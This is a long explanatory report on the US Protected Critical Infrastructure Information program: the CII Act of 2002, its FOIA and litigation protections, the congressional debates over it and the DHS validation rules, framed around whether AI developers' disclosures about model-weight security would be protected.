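# The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program and AI Security Disclosures

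## Why companies hesitated to report weaknesses to the government before 2002

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program receives confidential reports about weaknesses in essential United States systems, such as power grids, banks and telephone networks. Its legal basis is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (the CII Act), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. The main assurances for a company that voluntarily submits a report and follows the program's rules are that the government will not release the report to the public and that nobody may use it directly against the company in a civil suit.

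AI developers hold similar secrets. Suppose a developer's security team finds that an intruder could copy the model weights of its best system. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company considers telling the government, which may have seen the same intruder elsewhere and could alert other developers. Its lawyers want to know what will happen to the report.

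The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program might protect an AI company's security disclosures. But Congress wrote the Critical Infrastructure Information Act with utilities, banks and telephone companies in mind, and it is unclear whether the act covers a model's weights. Also, the Department of Homeland Security runs the program, while the federal center that tests frontier AI models is in the Commerce Department.

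The report in this example consists of weight-security information, which covers how a developer protects its model weights, where that protection is weak, and attempts to steal them. Other companies worried about giving the government this kind of information long before AI developers did. Electric utilities, banks and software companies had the same argument with the federal government in the late 1990s, and it led to the CII Act.

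### What a company risks by disclosing

The most discussed risk is a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone, including competitors and attackers, ask a federal agency for its records. At a May 2002 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *Securing Our Infrastructure* (2003), Senator Robert Bennett of Utah warned that Osama bin Laden could have a third party file a request and learn how well his attacks were working.

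Companies also worried that their reports could be used against them in lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. If someone stole an AI company's model weights and investors or customers sued, a memo to the government describing the weakness would be good evidence that the company knew about it, and when.

A regulator could also read the report and open an investigation, or pass it to another agency with the power to do so.

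Finally, the government might fail to keep companies' reports secret. At a June 2000 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *H.R. 4246, The Cyber Security Information Act of 2000* (2001), Joel Willemssen of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified that audits had found significant computer security weaknesses at 22 of the largest federal agencies. Michehl Gent, who headed the electricity industry's reliability council, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that for 20 years the industry had refused to draw up a list of its critical facilities for the government, because it had "no confidence that the government can keep that a secret."

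An exemption from FOIA keeps a company's reports from being released under that law, but it does not reduce the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action or leaks. Even so, much of the debate before 2002 was about FOIA.

### FOIA and Exemptions 3 and 4

Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. It gives any person or corporation, of any nationality, a presumptive right to existing, unpublished agency records on any topic (Moteff and Stevens, 2002, *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*). Agencies counted about 1.9 million requests in 2001. The act has nine exemptions, which generally permit an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate. A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency must then prove that it withheld the record properly.

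FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to be withheld. Congress can therefore exempt a whole category of records by passing a separate law instead of amending FOIA, as it would later do with the CII Act.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that comes from a person or company and is "privileged or confidential." Most disputes have been about the word "confidential." In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that voluntarily submitted information was protected if the submitter did not customarily make it public. This was still the leading decision on voluntary reports in 2000, but courts elsewhere had not widely adopted its test.

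A company deciding whether to report a weakness can learn sooner under Exemption 3 than under Exemption 4 whether its report will be protected. With a suitable Exemption 3 statute, it can check beforehand whether the report belongs to a protected category. Under Exemption 4, an official decides after someone requests the record, and a judge may decide again after that. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, requires agencies to notify a business before releasing its confidential commercial information and to consider its objections. If the agency still intends to release the record, the business can file a "reverse FOIA" suit to stop it.

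### What counts as critical infrastructure

*Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that governs the program, defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the United States that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

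Federal policy sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors:

- chemicals
- commercial facilities
- communications
- critical manufacturing
- dams
- the defense industrial base
- emergency services
- energy
- financial services
- food and agriculture
- government facilities
- healthcare and public health
- information technology
- nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- transportation
- water and wastewater

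The list of critical infrastructure has changed over time. The July 1996 executive order that began federal work on the subject named eight categories, according to the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) counts 17 sectors in a draft national plan from that year. AI has no sector of its own, and whether AI developers fit into an existing one depends on the statutory definition.

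### A policy that depended on volunteers

The 1996 order set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection. In its October 1997 report, the Commission called two-way sharing of information between government and industry indispensable and explained why so little of it happened. Companies feared for their reputations and competitive position, and expected costly investigations and liability if the government disclosed their information. The government did not want to expose intelligence sources or ongoing investigations. The Commission proposed a joint center to collect and analyze reports and, as Moteff and Stevens recount, briefly weighed the pros and cons of an Exemption 3 statute to protect those reports.

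In May 1998, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged industries to form what became known as information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), bodies through which companies in one industry pool reports of threats and pass some of them to the government. The directive did not address FOIA explicitly, although it ordered studies of liability and of legal obstacles to sharing. The White House made market incentives its first choice for protecting infrastructure and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market." That choice gave companies a good deal of leverage, because if the government was not going to compel reports, it had to make companies willing to send them.

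The government depended on companies to report weaknesses because they owned most of the infrastructure, though their exact share was unclear. At a June 2000 hearing before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Reform, Representative Tom Davis of Virginia put it at over 80 percent, and John Tritak, the Commerce Department official in charge of infrastructure assurance, put it at over 90. Two years later Bennett used 85 percent but admitted that he was "not quite sure of the number." These figures all appear to be rough estimates, but any of them would mean that the government needed the companies' cooperation.

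The voluntary approach started poorly. Several industries formed ISACs, but in April 2001 the General Accounting Office found that the private sector had formally shared little or no information with the government. The director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI unit meant to receive the reports, attributed this partly to uncertainty about FOIA. Moteff and Stevens mention a second cause in a footnote: nobody had agreed on what information the government needed, a problem that a secrecy law would not solve.

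### The Year 2000 model

Congress had a recent precedent in a 1998 law meant to encourage companies to share information about the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would misread dates after 31 December 1999. The law gave limited protection to what companies disclosed about their readiness, and its supporters credited it with making companies share more freely.

In April 2000 Davis and Representative Jim Moran introduced a bill on the same pattern. Davis (2000) said in *Introduction of the Cyber Security Information Act of 2000* that the protections would remove "the primary barrier" to sharing between government and industry. Under the bill, an agency could issue a special request for cyber security information. Companies' replies would be exempt from FOIA, and no government body or third party could use them, directly or indirectly, in a civil action. The bill also contained an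 antitrust exemption, since competitors who meet to compare weaknesses may appear to be fixing prices. Agencies and litigants could still obtain the same facts by other legal means.

The analogy with the Year 2000 problem was weaker than its supporters suggested. Jack Oslund, who spoke for a committee of telecommunications companies that advises the president, supported a FOIA exemption, but he pointed out to the House Committee on Government Reform that the earlier threat had been clearer and had come with a fixed deadline. Secrecy about a problem does the public fairly little harm if the problem ends on a known date, but cyber security threats have no such end date.

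### Did Exemption 4 already suffice?

Companies wanted certainty that the information they volunteered would be protected. Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2000) quotes L. Craig Johnstone of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as saying, "No protection, no information, plain and simple." In his oral testimony, he said that under the existing law, as soon as information began to flow, an attorney would argue that Exemption 4 did not apply. An agency would then review the question, and it might go to court. A company could regret volunteering information even if it won at every stage.

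Oslund added that the worry was growing because the telecommunications industry's existing exchange with the government was building a database, which people could request under FOIA. FOIA had hardly been a concern before, because the exchange had kept no database.

The main reply came from David Sobel, general counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that used FOIA heavily. Sobel (2002) argued that Exemption 4 already covered virtually everything an agency could properly withhold, and that the executive order and the reverse FOIA suit were further safeguards. He called industry's reluctance "at best, a misperception of current law," which should be corrected by explaining the law. He argued that a new exemption would bring years of litigation over its meaning, whereas the courts had been interpreting Exemption 4 for a quarter of a century. He added that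 supporters of a new exemption had not produced a single example of a voluntary report that Exemption 4 would fail to protect.

Nobody at these hearings seems to have met that challenge. Sobel's position was also credible coming from an advocate of disclosure, since he told the House subcommittee that requesters like him had lost most of the big Exemption 4 cases. He probably had the stronger argument about the state of the law, at least in the Washington court whose 1992 ruling he relied on.

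Ronald Dick, who ran the FBI's infrastructure center, agreed that existing law could protect the information but thought this hardly mattered. If the private sector did not think the law was clear, he told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, "then by definition it is not clear." He cited a survey in which 90 percent of respondents had detected security breaches in the past year but only 34 percent had reported them to law enforcement. The main reasons they gave for not reporting were bad publicity and the concern that competitors might use the news against them. These reasons are consistent with a fear of disclosure under FOIA, but they would also discourage companies from reporting if FOIA did not exist.

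Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains computer security staff, gave the evidence that supporters of a new exemption would find hardest to answer. The financial industry's ISAC had built a reporting system that concealed who had filed a report, which should have removed the fear of exposure. According to Paller, almost none of the members used it to report attacks in progress. The exceptions were victims that had hired the ISAC's own operator to handle the incident, and in those cases the operator entered the data. He concluded that companies would report such attacks only if they were required to. Ty Sagalow, a board member of the same ISAC, told the committee that members had promised to disclose substantially more once the legal obstacles were gone. Paller's evidence is stronger because it describes what members did rather than what they said they would do, though he gave no figures.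 It also concerned only attacks in progress, and a developer that finds a hole before anyone has used it is under less pressure and may be easier to persuade.

### What a shield might hide

Open-government and environmental groups also objected to shielding companies from publicity and liability, which push them to fix weaknesses. This objection would hold even if industry were right about Exemption 4. Sobel argued that without those pressures, the law would protect "the negligent as well as the diligent." Rena Steinzor, a law professor who testified for the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought the Senate version was even worse, because it barred any party from using submitted information in civil actions and did not require companies to fix the weaknesses they reported.

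The Justice Department shared some of this concern. Its witness, John Malcolm, favored a FOIA exemption but feared a "document dump," in which a company that sees an investigation coming hands over its damaging files to put them out of reach. Bennett, who had sponsored the Senate bill with Senator Jon Kyl, answered that the critics were wrong to assume the records would be open without his bill. Without protection, he argued, a company's chief executive and lawyer would agree to tell no one, so regulators and plaintiffs would not get the information either.

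Bennett's answer is strong when the company would otherwise have stayed silent. It is much weaker when the information would have come out anyway, through an inspection or a lawsuit, and the company submits it first. The outcome then depends on whether the law leaves those other routes open and how broadly a court reads the ban on using what the company submitted.

### The eve of the act

The House bill of 2000 never left committee. Two successors followed in 2001, one in each chamber, but neither had left committee by the end of August 2002. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed the politics of the subject. On 26 September President Bush wrote to the chairman of the telecommunications advisory committee that he supported a "narrowly-drafted exception" to FOIA for information about corporate vulnerabilities. His June 2002 proposal for a Department of Homeland Security was broader and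 would have exempted any voluntarily provided information about vulnerabilities to terrorism that was, or ever had been, in the new department's possession.

The House and a Senate committee each rewrote the proposal. The House passed a homeland security bill in July 2002 with more detailed protections, which also barred direct use of the information in civil suits. The Senate committee approved a narrower version that largely wrote the 1992 court ruling into law. Stevens (2003) notes in *Homeland Security Act of 2002* that this version gave no immunity from civil liability. Public-interest groups preferred the Senate text. Infrastructure companies found it acceptable but hoped to gain some of the House bill's protections. The Senate planned to take up its bill on 3 September.

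## What Congress enacted in 2002

The full Senate never voted on the narrower text that its committee approved in July 2002. Senator Joseph Lieberman's homeland security bill contained that text, but Senator Robert Byrd filibustered the bill and its supporters lost a vote to end debate. At the end of September, Moulton (2002) pointed out in *FOIA Constancy in Senate Homeland Security* that a rival bill from Senators Phil Gramm and Zell Miller used the same FOIA language. The compromise text therefore still had a fair chance of surviving.

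It disappeared after the November election, when Congress was hurrying to create the new department and the Senate accepted large parts of the House bill. The new version, *H.R. 5710* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2002), appeared on 13 November and had a subtitle on critical infrastructure information. Stevens notes that the provisions that became law repeat the House's July text verbatim.

On 19 November Senate Democrats tried to amend the bill and lost 52 to 47. According to *Homeland Security Act criminalizes leaks of business information* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002), their amendment did not change the FOIA provisions, but public-interest groups had hoped it would allow time to reopen them. Senator Bennett, who had promised to defend the compromise, voted for the bill without the compromise in it. President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act, which included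 the CII Act as a subtitle, on 25 November.

Congress paid little attention to the FOIA provisions in those last weeks, so the House floor debate of 26 July is the best record of what members thought they were passing.

### The House text and the Senate compromise

Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont led the negotiations over the compromise, and his office explained it to supporters in a memo, Carle (2002), in *Leahy leads successful effort to scale back proposed FOIA exemption*. The main differences from the text that became law are these:

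| | House text (enacted) | Senate compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from FOIA | Information, including the submitter's identity | Records that the company supplied |
| Subject | Attacks, weaknesses, and related operational problems and solutions | Vulnerabilities of, and threats to, critical infrastructure |
| Reports that satisfy a legal duty or help win a government benefit | Not excluded as such, though licensing, permitting and regulatory material is | Excluded |
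| Civil suits | No direct use without the submitter's consent | No restriction |
| State disclosure laws | No release of information that states receive under the act | No override |
| Federal officials who leak | Up to a year in prison | No criminal penalty |
| Audit of the program | None required | General Accounting Office report within 18 months |

The difference in the first row affects records that the government creates. If a utility described a weakness over the telephone and an official wrote a memo about the call, the compromise would have left that memo open to FOIA requests, as Carle explains, because the government created it. The enacted text protects the information itself, so the protection can extend to the memo.

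The audit would have counted the companies that submitted records and the requests the department granted or refused. This would have given Congress an early measure of whether secrecy produced more reports, which was the argument for the law.

### What qualifies for protection

The act is now codified at sections 671 to 674 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. To qualify for its protections, a company must voluntarily submit critical infrastructure information (CII) to a "covered Federal agency" and mark it with an express statement. The submission must be for the agency's use in protecting infrastructure, or for analysis, warning, recovery or an "other informational purpose."

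CII is information that is not customarily in the public domain and that relates to the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems. A protected system is a service, process or computer system that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. Stevens sets out the three kinds of information in the definition:

- actual, potential or threatened attacks and similar conduct, physical or computer-based, that break the law, harm interstate commerce or threaten public health or safety
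- the ability of infrastructure or protected systems to resist attack, including security tests, risk evaluations and audits
- past or planned operational problems and solutions, such as repair, recovery and insurance, to the extent that they relate to an attack or a similar failure

The wording of the 2002 law is broad. Moteff and Stevens cite a critique of an earlier bill with the same wording. According to that critique, "similar conduct" that "harms interstate commerce" could include an accident that briefly interrupts a business, and "other informational purpose" could cover almost anything.

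The only covered agency is the Department of Homeland Security. The *Congressional Record* shows that Representative Tom Davis offered an amendment on the House floor to add any agency that the department designated or shared CII with. Representative Chris Cannon of Utah supported it, arguing that the president might want other departments to receive reports of vulnerabilities. Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut replied that it would "take a bad idea and make it worse," and the House rejected it. The CII Act therefore doesn't protect a report that a company sends straight to another department, such as Commerce. If Homeland Security passes a protected report to another agency, however, the restrictions still apply there.

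A submission is "voluntary" if Homeland Security has not exercised legal authority to compel it. Under the Senate compromise, a submission would not have counted as voluntary if the department had that authority, even if it had not used it. Only Homeland Security's powers matter under the enacted test, so a company can volunteer to the department a fact that another regulator could demand. An information sharing organization may submit on behalf of its members.

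In a lawsuit under the securities laws, the definition excludes certain documents filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission or federal banking regulators, and anything that accompanied an offer or sale of securities. A company that described its security measures in a prospectus therefore cannot keep the prospectus from investors who sue. In all cases, the definition also excludes information that a company submits, or an agency relies on, as a basis for licensing or permitting decisions or during regulatory proceedings.

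The company makes the express statement by marking the information, in writing, as submitted voluntarily and with the expectation of protection under the CII Act. If an engineer reports a weakness by telephone, the company must send a similar written statement within a reasonable period.

### The six protections

The protections are in section 673(a)(1) of the U.S. Code, in subparagraphs (A) to (F).

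Subparagraph (A) exempts the information, and the identity of whoever submitted it, from disclosure under FOIA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) confirmed that this protection falls under Exemption 3. An official therefore has no discretion to release properly submitted CII. This gave industry the certainty it had wanted, but only for information that meets the definition.

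Subparagraph (B) exempts protected submissions from the rules on "ex parte" communications, which are private conversations with officials who are deciding a case. In a formal proceeding, an agency must decide on the basis of the record, and an interested party may not discuss the merits with the decision maker in private. If that happens, the agency must put the conversation on the public record, and the party responsible can lose its claim. Under the exemption, a company with a case pending could warn officials about a weakness without its opponents learning of it. The benefit is probably small. Stevens observes that formal proceedings are a very small part of most agencies' work, and information that a company submits during regulatory proceedings does not count as voluntary.

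Under subparagraph (C), no federal, state or local authority or third party may use the information "directly" in a civil action under federal or state law without the submitter's written consent. The bill that Davis introduced in 2000 would have barred indirect use as well. The act does not define "directly," but on its ordinary meaning, the submission could not be used as evidence, while an opponent could still prove the same facts with other documents. The protection applies only if the company submitted the information in good faith, which gives a judge some room to deal with the "document dump" that the Justice Department had feared.

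Subparagraph (D) restricts federal officers and employees. Without written consent, they may use or disclose the information only for the purposes of the CII Act, with three exceptions:

- to further an investigation or the prosecution of a criminal act
- to inform either house of Congress, or a committee with jurisdiction over the matter
- to inform the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the present name of the General Accounting Office

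This subparagraph probably matters more to a regulated company than the ban on use in lawsuits. Stevens reads subparagraph (C) as not restricting regulatory and enforcement actions. But a Homeland Security analyst who finds a safety violation in a protected report could send the report to a prosecutor, yet would have trouble sending it to a regulator for a civil penalty, since punishing violations is not obviously a purpose of the act. The phrase "an investigation or the prosecution of a criminal act" might, on a loose reading, also cover civil investigations, although Stevens takes both "investigation" and "prosecution" to refer to crimes.

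The exceptions for Congress and GAO permit disclosure. But in the passage of his signing statement that Stevens quotes, Bush (2002, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) said the executive branch would not read this provision as an independent duty to share the information. He also said the executive branch could still withhold material that could harm national security or its own deliberations.

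Subparagraph (E) covers state and local governments, which often need to know about weaknesses in a local dam or pipeline but have their own disclosure laws. A government that receives protected information may not release it under those laws, and may not pass it to anyone else without the submitter's written consent. It may use the information only to protect critical infrastructure or protected systems, or for the investigations and prosecutions that subparagraph (D) permits.

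Under subparagraph (F), a protected submission does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Ordinarily, a company that shows a confidential legal memo to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it in court, and a trade secret lasts only while its owner keeps it secret. The subparagraph therefore allows a company's lawyers to show the government documents they would normally keep inside the company.

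### Officials who disclose

Section 673(f) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to knowingly disclose protected CII without legal authority. Offenders face a fine, up to one year in prison, or both, and must also lose their jobs.

Leahy (2003), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, called the criminal penalty "unprecedented" and argued that CII now had more comprehensive protection under criminal law than classified information did. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press thought it ironic that the same Congress had rejected a bill to criminalize leaks of classified material. The comparison with classified information is awkward for the act's supporters, but "unprecedented" is an overstatement. As Stevens points out, the penalty resembles the one in the Trade Secrets Act, under which federal employees already faced a fine, a year in prison and dismissal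 for revealing companies' confidential business information.

Federal whistleblower law protects employees who reveal lawbreaking or serious danger to the public, but generally not if another law prohibits the disclosure. An employee who gave protected CII to a newspaper would therefore risk prosecution. In Stevens's analysis, an employee would appear to be safe in taking it to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. Stevens also thought a court was unlikely to apply the penalty to members of Congress, although the act does not exempt them by name.

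### What the act leaves out

The CII Act protects only the information a company submits and does not make the company immune from suit. If a utility's negligence causes a blackout, its customers can still sue and win, as long as they prove negligence without relying directly on what the utility told Homeland Security. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press nevertheless reported in 2002 that companies had gained "immunity from civil liability" if their information revealed wrongdoing, and Leahy often used the word "immunity" too.

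Under section 673(d), a voluntary report to Homeland Security also does not satisfy a company's duty under another law to report an incident to a federal agency. The company must still file the required report separately, and the CII Act does not cover that filing.

Section 674 rules out any private right of action, so a company cannot go to court to enforce the act if the government fails to meet its obligations. If an official leaks a report, the Justice Department can prosecute the official, but the company would have to sue under some other law. By then its competitors or attackers may have read the report, which is a weakness in a law designed to make companies trust the government.

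Finally, submitting a document to Homeland Security does not prevent others from lawfully obtaining the copy in the company's own files. Under Section 673(c), federal, state and local authorities, and any third party, may still obtain the same information in other lawful ways and use it as the law permits. They may also use information that has been properly disclosed to the public.

### Could companies bury evidence?

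Environmental and press groups continued to argue that companies would hide evidence of wrongdoing by volunteering it to the government, and they had some unexpected allies. Mark Tapscott of the conservative Heritage Foundation wrote in the *Washington Post* in November that clever operators could use the administration's original proposal to hide embarrassing or criminal information, and that the House version kept the flaw. A *Post* editorial in February 2003 warned that a company might get ahead of environmental regulators by disclosing incriminating material first.

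In the best-known example, which Leahy gave, a factory is leaching arsenic into the groundwater and reports this to Homeland Security as CII. The department cannot give the report to local health authorities for an enforcement case, and neighbors who drank the water cannot use it in a suit for damages. In an earlier version, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quoted, Leahy wrongly said that the information could not be used in a criminal proceeding either. The act makes an exception for crimes.

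The act's defenders answered that the same facts would remain available elsewhere. Representative Jim Moran told the House that the provisions contained "no immunity from liability," no limit on discovery and "no free pass on criminal activity," and that companies would still have to make every disclosure required by the clean air and water laws. The House committee's report, which Stevens quotes, excluded from protection "information required under any health, safety, or environmental law." In the arsenic case, the neighbors could have their water tested and demand the factory's internal records before trial, and the Environmental Protection Agency could send an inspector.

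Leahy doubted that this would work in practice. He predicted that a company would tie regulators up in litigation by claiming that their evidence came from the protected submission. Moteff and Stevens also found some uncertainty among public-interest groups about whether a victim could use subpoenaed documents in a lawsuit if the company had already sent the same documents to the department.

The defenders seem right about what the text permits. It bars only direct use, and the clause on independently obtained information would make little sense if a company could keep a document out of every lawsuit by sending the government a copy. The critics have a better argument about detection. The neighbors have to suspect arsenic before they test for it, and an official who learns of the pollution from a protected report can do little to help them unless there has been a crime or the danger calls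 for a public warning.

Leahy also argued that the act would discourage warnings. If a laboratory reported poor security and anthrax escaped three weeks later, he said, the department could not promptly warn the public without seeking the laboratory's consent. Section 673(g) partly addresses this objection by authorizing warnings to companies, other governments and the general public. But the government must take appropriate steps to conceal the source and any proprietary details, which is easy enough when it warns internet providers about a software flaw but much harder when the warning concerns one laboratory. An official facing a possible prison sentence may well hesitate to issue such a warning.

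Representative Henry Waxman of California also raised a concern about lobbying. A House committee had accepted his amendment to exclude information that companies submitted while lobbying a covered agency, but the select committee that assembled the final House bill removed it. Davis, who had supported the exclusion, guessed that the committee had found it redundant because a request for a favor is not CII. That reasoning is plausible for a bare request, but less convincing when the request comes with a genuine account of the company's weaknesses.

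In the 26 July debate, members also returned to whether a new exemption was needed. Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois said that she and her colleagues had repeatedly asked the FBI and the Commerce Department for one case in which an agency had released volunteered information against a company's wishes, and had received none. Davis said that companies had recently been reluctant to tell the government about flaws in a protocol used to manage equipment across the internet, because they feared it would have to publish them. Schakowsky replied that this showed only that companies did not trust the government, and suggested that the government might require the information if it was so vital. The House voted 240 to 188 against her amendment to delete the whole subtitle, according to the *Congressional Record*.

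Opponents tried again when the new Congress met in January 2003. A Senate bill, S. 6, revived the compromise language, and in March Leahy introduced the Restoration of Freedom of Information Act with Lieberman and three other senators. That bill would have replaced the entire CII Act with the compromise. Leahy said that industry groups had told Bennett in 2002 that they could share information on those terms. If true, this undercuts the case for the broader law.

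Neither bill became law, and the six protections remain almost as Congress passed them. Only one later amendment to section 673, from 2012, responds to the critics. It confirms that federal employees may disclose independently obtained information under the whistleblower law. On its face, it does not cover an employee who learned of the danger only from a protected submission.

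## How a submission is validated: the rules of 2004 and 2006 as they stand today

Congress left the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to work out how to receive, check and store submissions under the CII Act. The department's procedures are in Title 6, part 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. DHS issued an interim rule in February 2004, replaced it with a final rule in September 2006 and made technical corrections in December 2022. The text in force in 2026 is essentially the 2006 rule.

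### From the interim rule to the final rule

The rulemaking began with DHS's *Procedures for Handling Critical Infrastructure Information* (2003), a proposal that drew 117 sets of comments. DHS wanted to allow "indirect submission," in which a company gives its report to any federal agency and that agency forwards it to DHS. The department hoped to use the working relationships that many infrastructure owners already had with other agencies. Twenty comments raised concerns about this. Some argued that DHS had no authority to protect information sent to other agencies, and some that reports would be easier to leak or misuse if more agencies handled them.

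DHS's *Procedures for Handling Critical Infrastructure Information; Interim Rule* (2004) took effect on 20 February and did not allow indirect submission. DHS said this would be too hard to oversee at that stage, but it expected to allow it later. The program office at first accepted only paper and physical media such as floppy disks and CDs.

DHS then received another 20 sets of comments on indirect submission, according to the preamble to the final rule in the Federal Register (2006). Nine opposed it, six found it problematic, and five warned that a ban would disrupt their normal dealings with other agencies. As a compromise, DHS allowed certain federal employees outside the program office, called designees, to receive submissions on the office's behalf and forward them to the office, which still decides whether they qualify. The program manager normally authorizes designees only at an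 agency that has appointed a PCII officer, trained its staff, taken steps to comply with the rule and agreed to let the program office check its compliance at any time.

The final rule also introduced the categorical inclusion, which lets the program manager declare a type of information to be PCII in advance. A submission of that type counts as validated as soon as the program office or a designee receives it, if it carries the express statement. A commenter had suggested that DHS approve a whole class of records once instead of reviewing each document. DHS wanted to speed up validation and give companies more certainty.

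The open-government group OMB Watch thought the department had gone too far. Adams (2006), writing for the group in *DHS Fails to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, said the final rule "opens the door to misuse by the private sector." Categorical inclusions make this worry more serious because no official has to read the individual document before it becomes PCII. The risk of misuse depends on how narrowly the program manager defines each category.

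Most of the other changes also favored submitters:

| | Interim rule (2004) | Final rule (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive a submission | The program office and designees within DHS | Also designees in other federal agencies |
| Who may validate it | The program manager or designees | The program manager alone, except under a categorical inclusion |
| What the submitter certifies | The submission is voluntary, is not a substitute for a legal duty and is not customarily public; whether another agency requires it, and under what law | The information is not customarily public |
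| Written follow-up to an oral report | Within 15 days | Within a reasonable period |
| A submission that fails | DHS could keep it for law enforcement or national security reasons | DHS returns or destroys it |
| Grounds for losing PCII status | The submitter's request; the information was customarily public, is legally available to the public, or must by law go to DHS | The submitter's request; the information was customarily public when submitted |

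Under the interim rule, a company had to name any law that required it to give the same information to another agency. This helped the program office notice when a company was volunteering something it already had to report elsewhere. The final rule dropped this requirement.

DHS considered a larger rewrite in *Updates to Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program* (2016), which sought comments on letting state governments use categorical inclusions and letting a company cover weeks or months of documents about one incident with a single express statement. Neither change has been added to the rule. CISA describes the December 2022 amendments as the first update since 2006, and the Federal Register notice describes them as non-substantive. The amendments named CISA as the program's operator, clarified that an electronic submission needs only one express statement, and specified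 that deadlines run in calendar days.

The 2022 amendments also seem to have introduced a small error. The definition of PCII used to cite section 29.6(f), the paragraph on categorical inclusions, but now cites section 29.6(h), which does not exist. The error is probably harmless, since paragraph (f) itself treats the information as validated.

### What a company has to send

Section 29.5 sets four requirements:

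- **Recipient:** The company voluntarily submits the information, directly or indirectly, to the program office or a designee. Information that reaches neither does not qualify.
- **Purpose:** The submission serves one of the purposes listed in the act, such as analysis or warning.
- **Express statement:** The submission carries the written marking that the act requires.
- **Certification:** Someone with authority to act for the company signs a statement that gives contact details and certifies that the information is not customarily in the public domain.

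CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection* gives the practical details. A submitter must own the information or represent its owner, and federal agencies may not submit. The program office accepts submissions through a website, by mail and by telephone, and recommends contacting it first to check the format. Under the current rule, a company that telephones has a "reasonable period" to follow up in writing. CISA's instructions still give it 15 calendar days, as the interim rule did, so a cautious company would follow up within 15 days. The instructions also still require that a submission not replace compliance with a regulatory requirement, although the certification in the rule no longer mentions this.

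Several definitions in section 29.2 make these requirements easier to meet. Information is "in the public domain" only if someone lawfully, properly and regularly discloses it to the public at large, and information about the security of a system or facility never counts as public. A single leak of a utility's security audit should therefore not prevent the utility from submitting it.

The definitions also limit the act's exclusion for information from regulatory proceedings to proceedings in which DHS is the decision maker. A pipeline company could therefore volunteer a document it had already filed in another agency's licensing case. DHS argued that it could not feasibly find out whether a company had ever given the same information to any other federal, state or local body. Information that supports an application for a DHS security grant also counts as voluntary.

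Under the rules, a company submits information "in good faith" if the information could reasonably be defined as CII, and validation conclusively establishes good faith. If this definition is a valid reading of the statute, judges have much less room to use the act's good-faith condition against a "document dump."

### The presumption of protection

Under section 29.6, the program office must treat a submission as PCII from the moment the office or a designee receives it until the office makes a final decision. The express statement alone is enough to start this presumption. If the signed certification is missing, the information stays protected while the office requests the certification.

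Some commenters on the original proposal objected that information should not qualify for protection merely because DHS had received it. DHS replied that it had to presume submissions qualified in order to promote sharing. This seems right, since a company would otherwise have to submit its most sensitive reports before it knew whether anyone could obtain them on request.

Five time limits apply, each of 30 calendar days:

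- The office or a designee must acknowledge a submission within 30 days of receiving it and assign it a tracking number. An acknowledgment does not mean that the submission has passed review.
- If the submission is procedurally defective, the office must tell the company within 30 days of receiving it.
- The company then has 30 days from the day it receives that notice to correct the defect.
- If the office reaches an initial decision that the information does not qualify, it must receive the company's answer within 30 days of the date on the notice.
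- After a final refusal, the office has 30 days to return the submission.

The program manager must review a submission "as soon as practicable" but has no deadline for the validation decision. Before both the interim and the final rule, commenters asked for a fixed period, but DHS refused because its resources were limited and it could not predict how many submissions would arrive. Delay does the company little harm, because the presumption gives it the same protection in the meantime, but it may harm the public more, since a document that does not qualify stays secret until the review ends.

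Only the program manager may validate a submission outside a categorical inclusion. The manager does not have to separate the sensitive passages from the rest. In 2016 DHS confirmed that if a submission qualifies, all of it becomes PCII. The department had decided against "portion marking," in which submitters label the passages that need protection, because it feared this would discourage full disclosure. An entire long report may therefore become PCII even if only a few pages describe a weakness.

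### Refusal and loss of status

If the program manager doubts that a submission qualifies, the office sends the company an initial decision and invites it to explain further or supply whatever is missing. The company may withdraw the submission before the final decision. It also tells the office whether to return the information, destroy it or keep it without protection if the office refuses the submission. If the company does not answer in time, the initial decision becomes final and the office returns the submission, or destroys it if returning it is impractical.

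Under the rule, a company cannot appeal a refusal. Two commenters asked for an appeals process before the interim rule was issued, and DHS answered that appeals would keep ineligible information protected for longer. DHS also declined to require the office to explain its refusals. For a company that mainly fears disclosure, getting the document back removes much of the risk.

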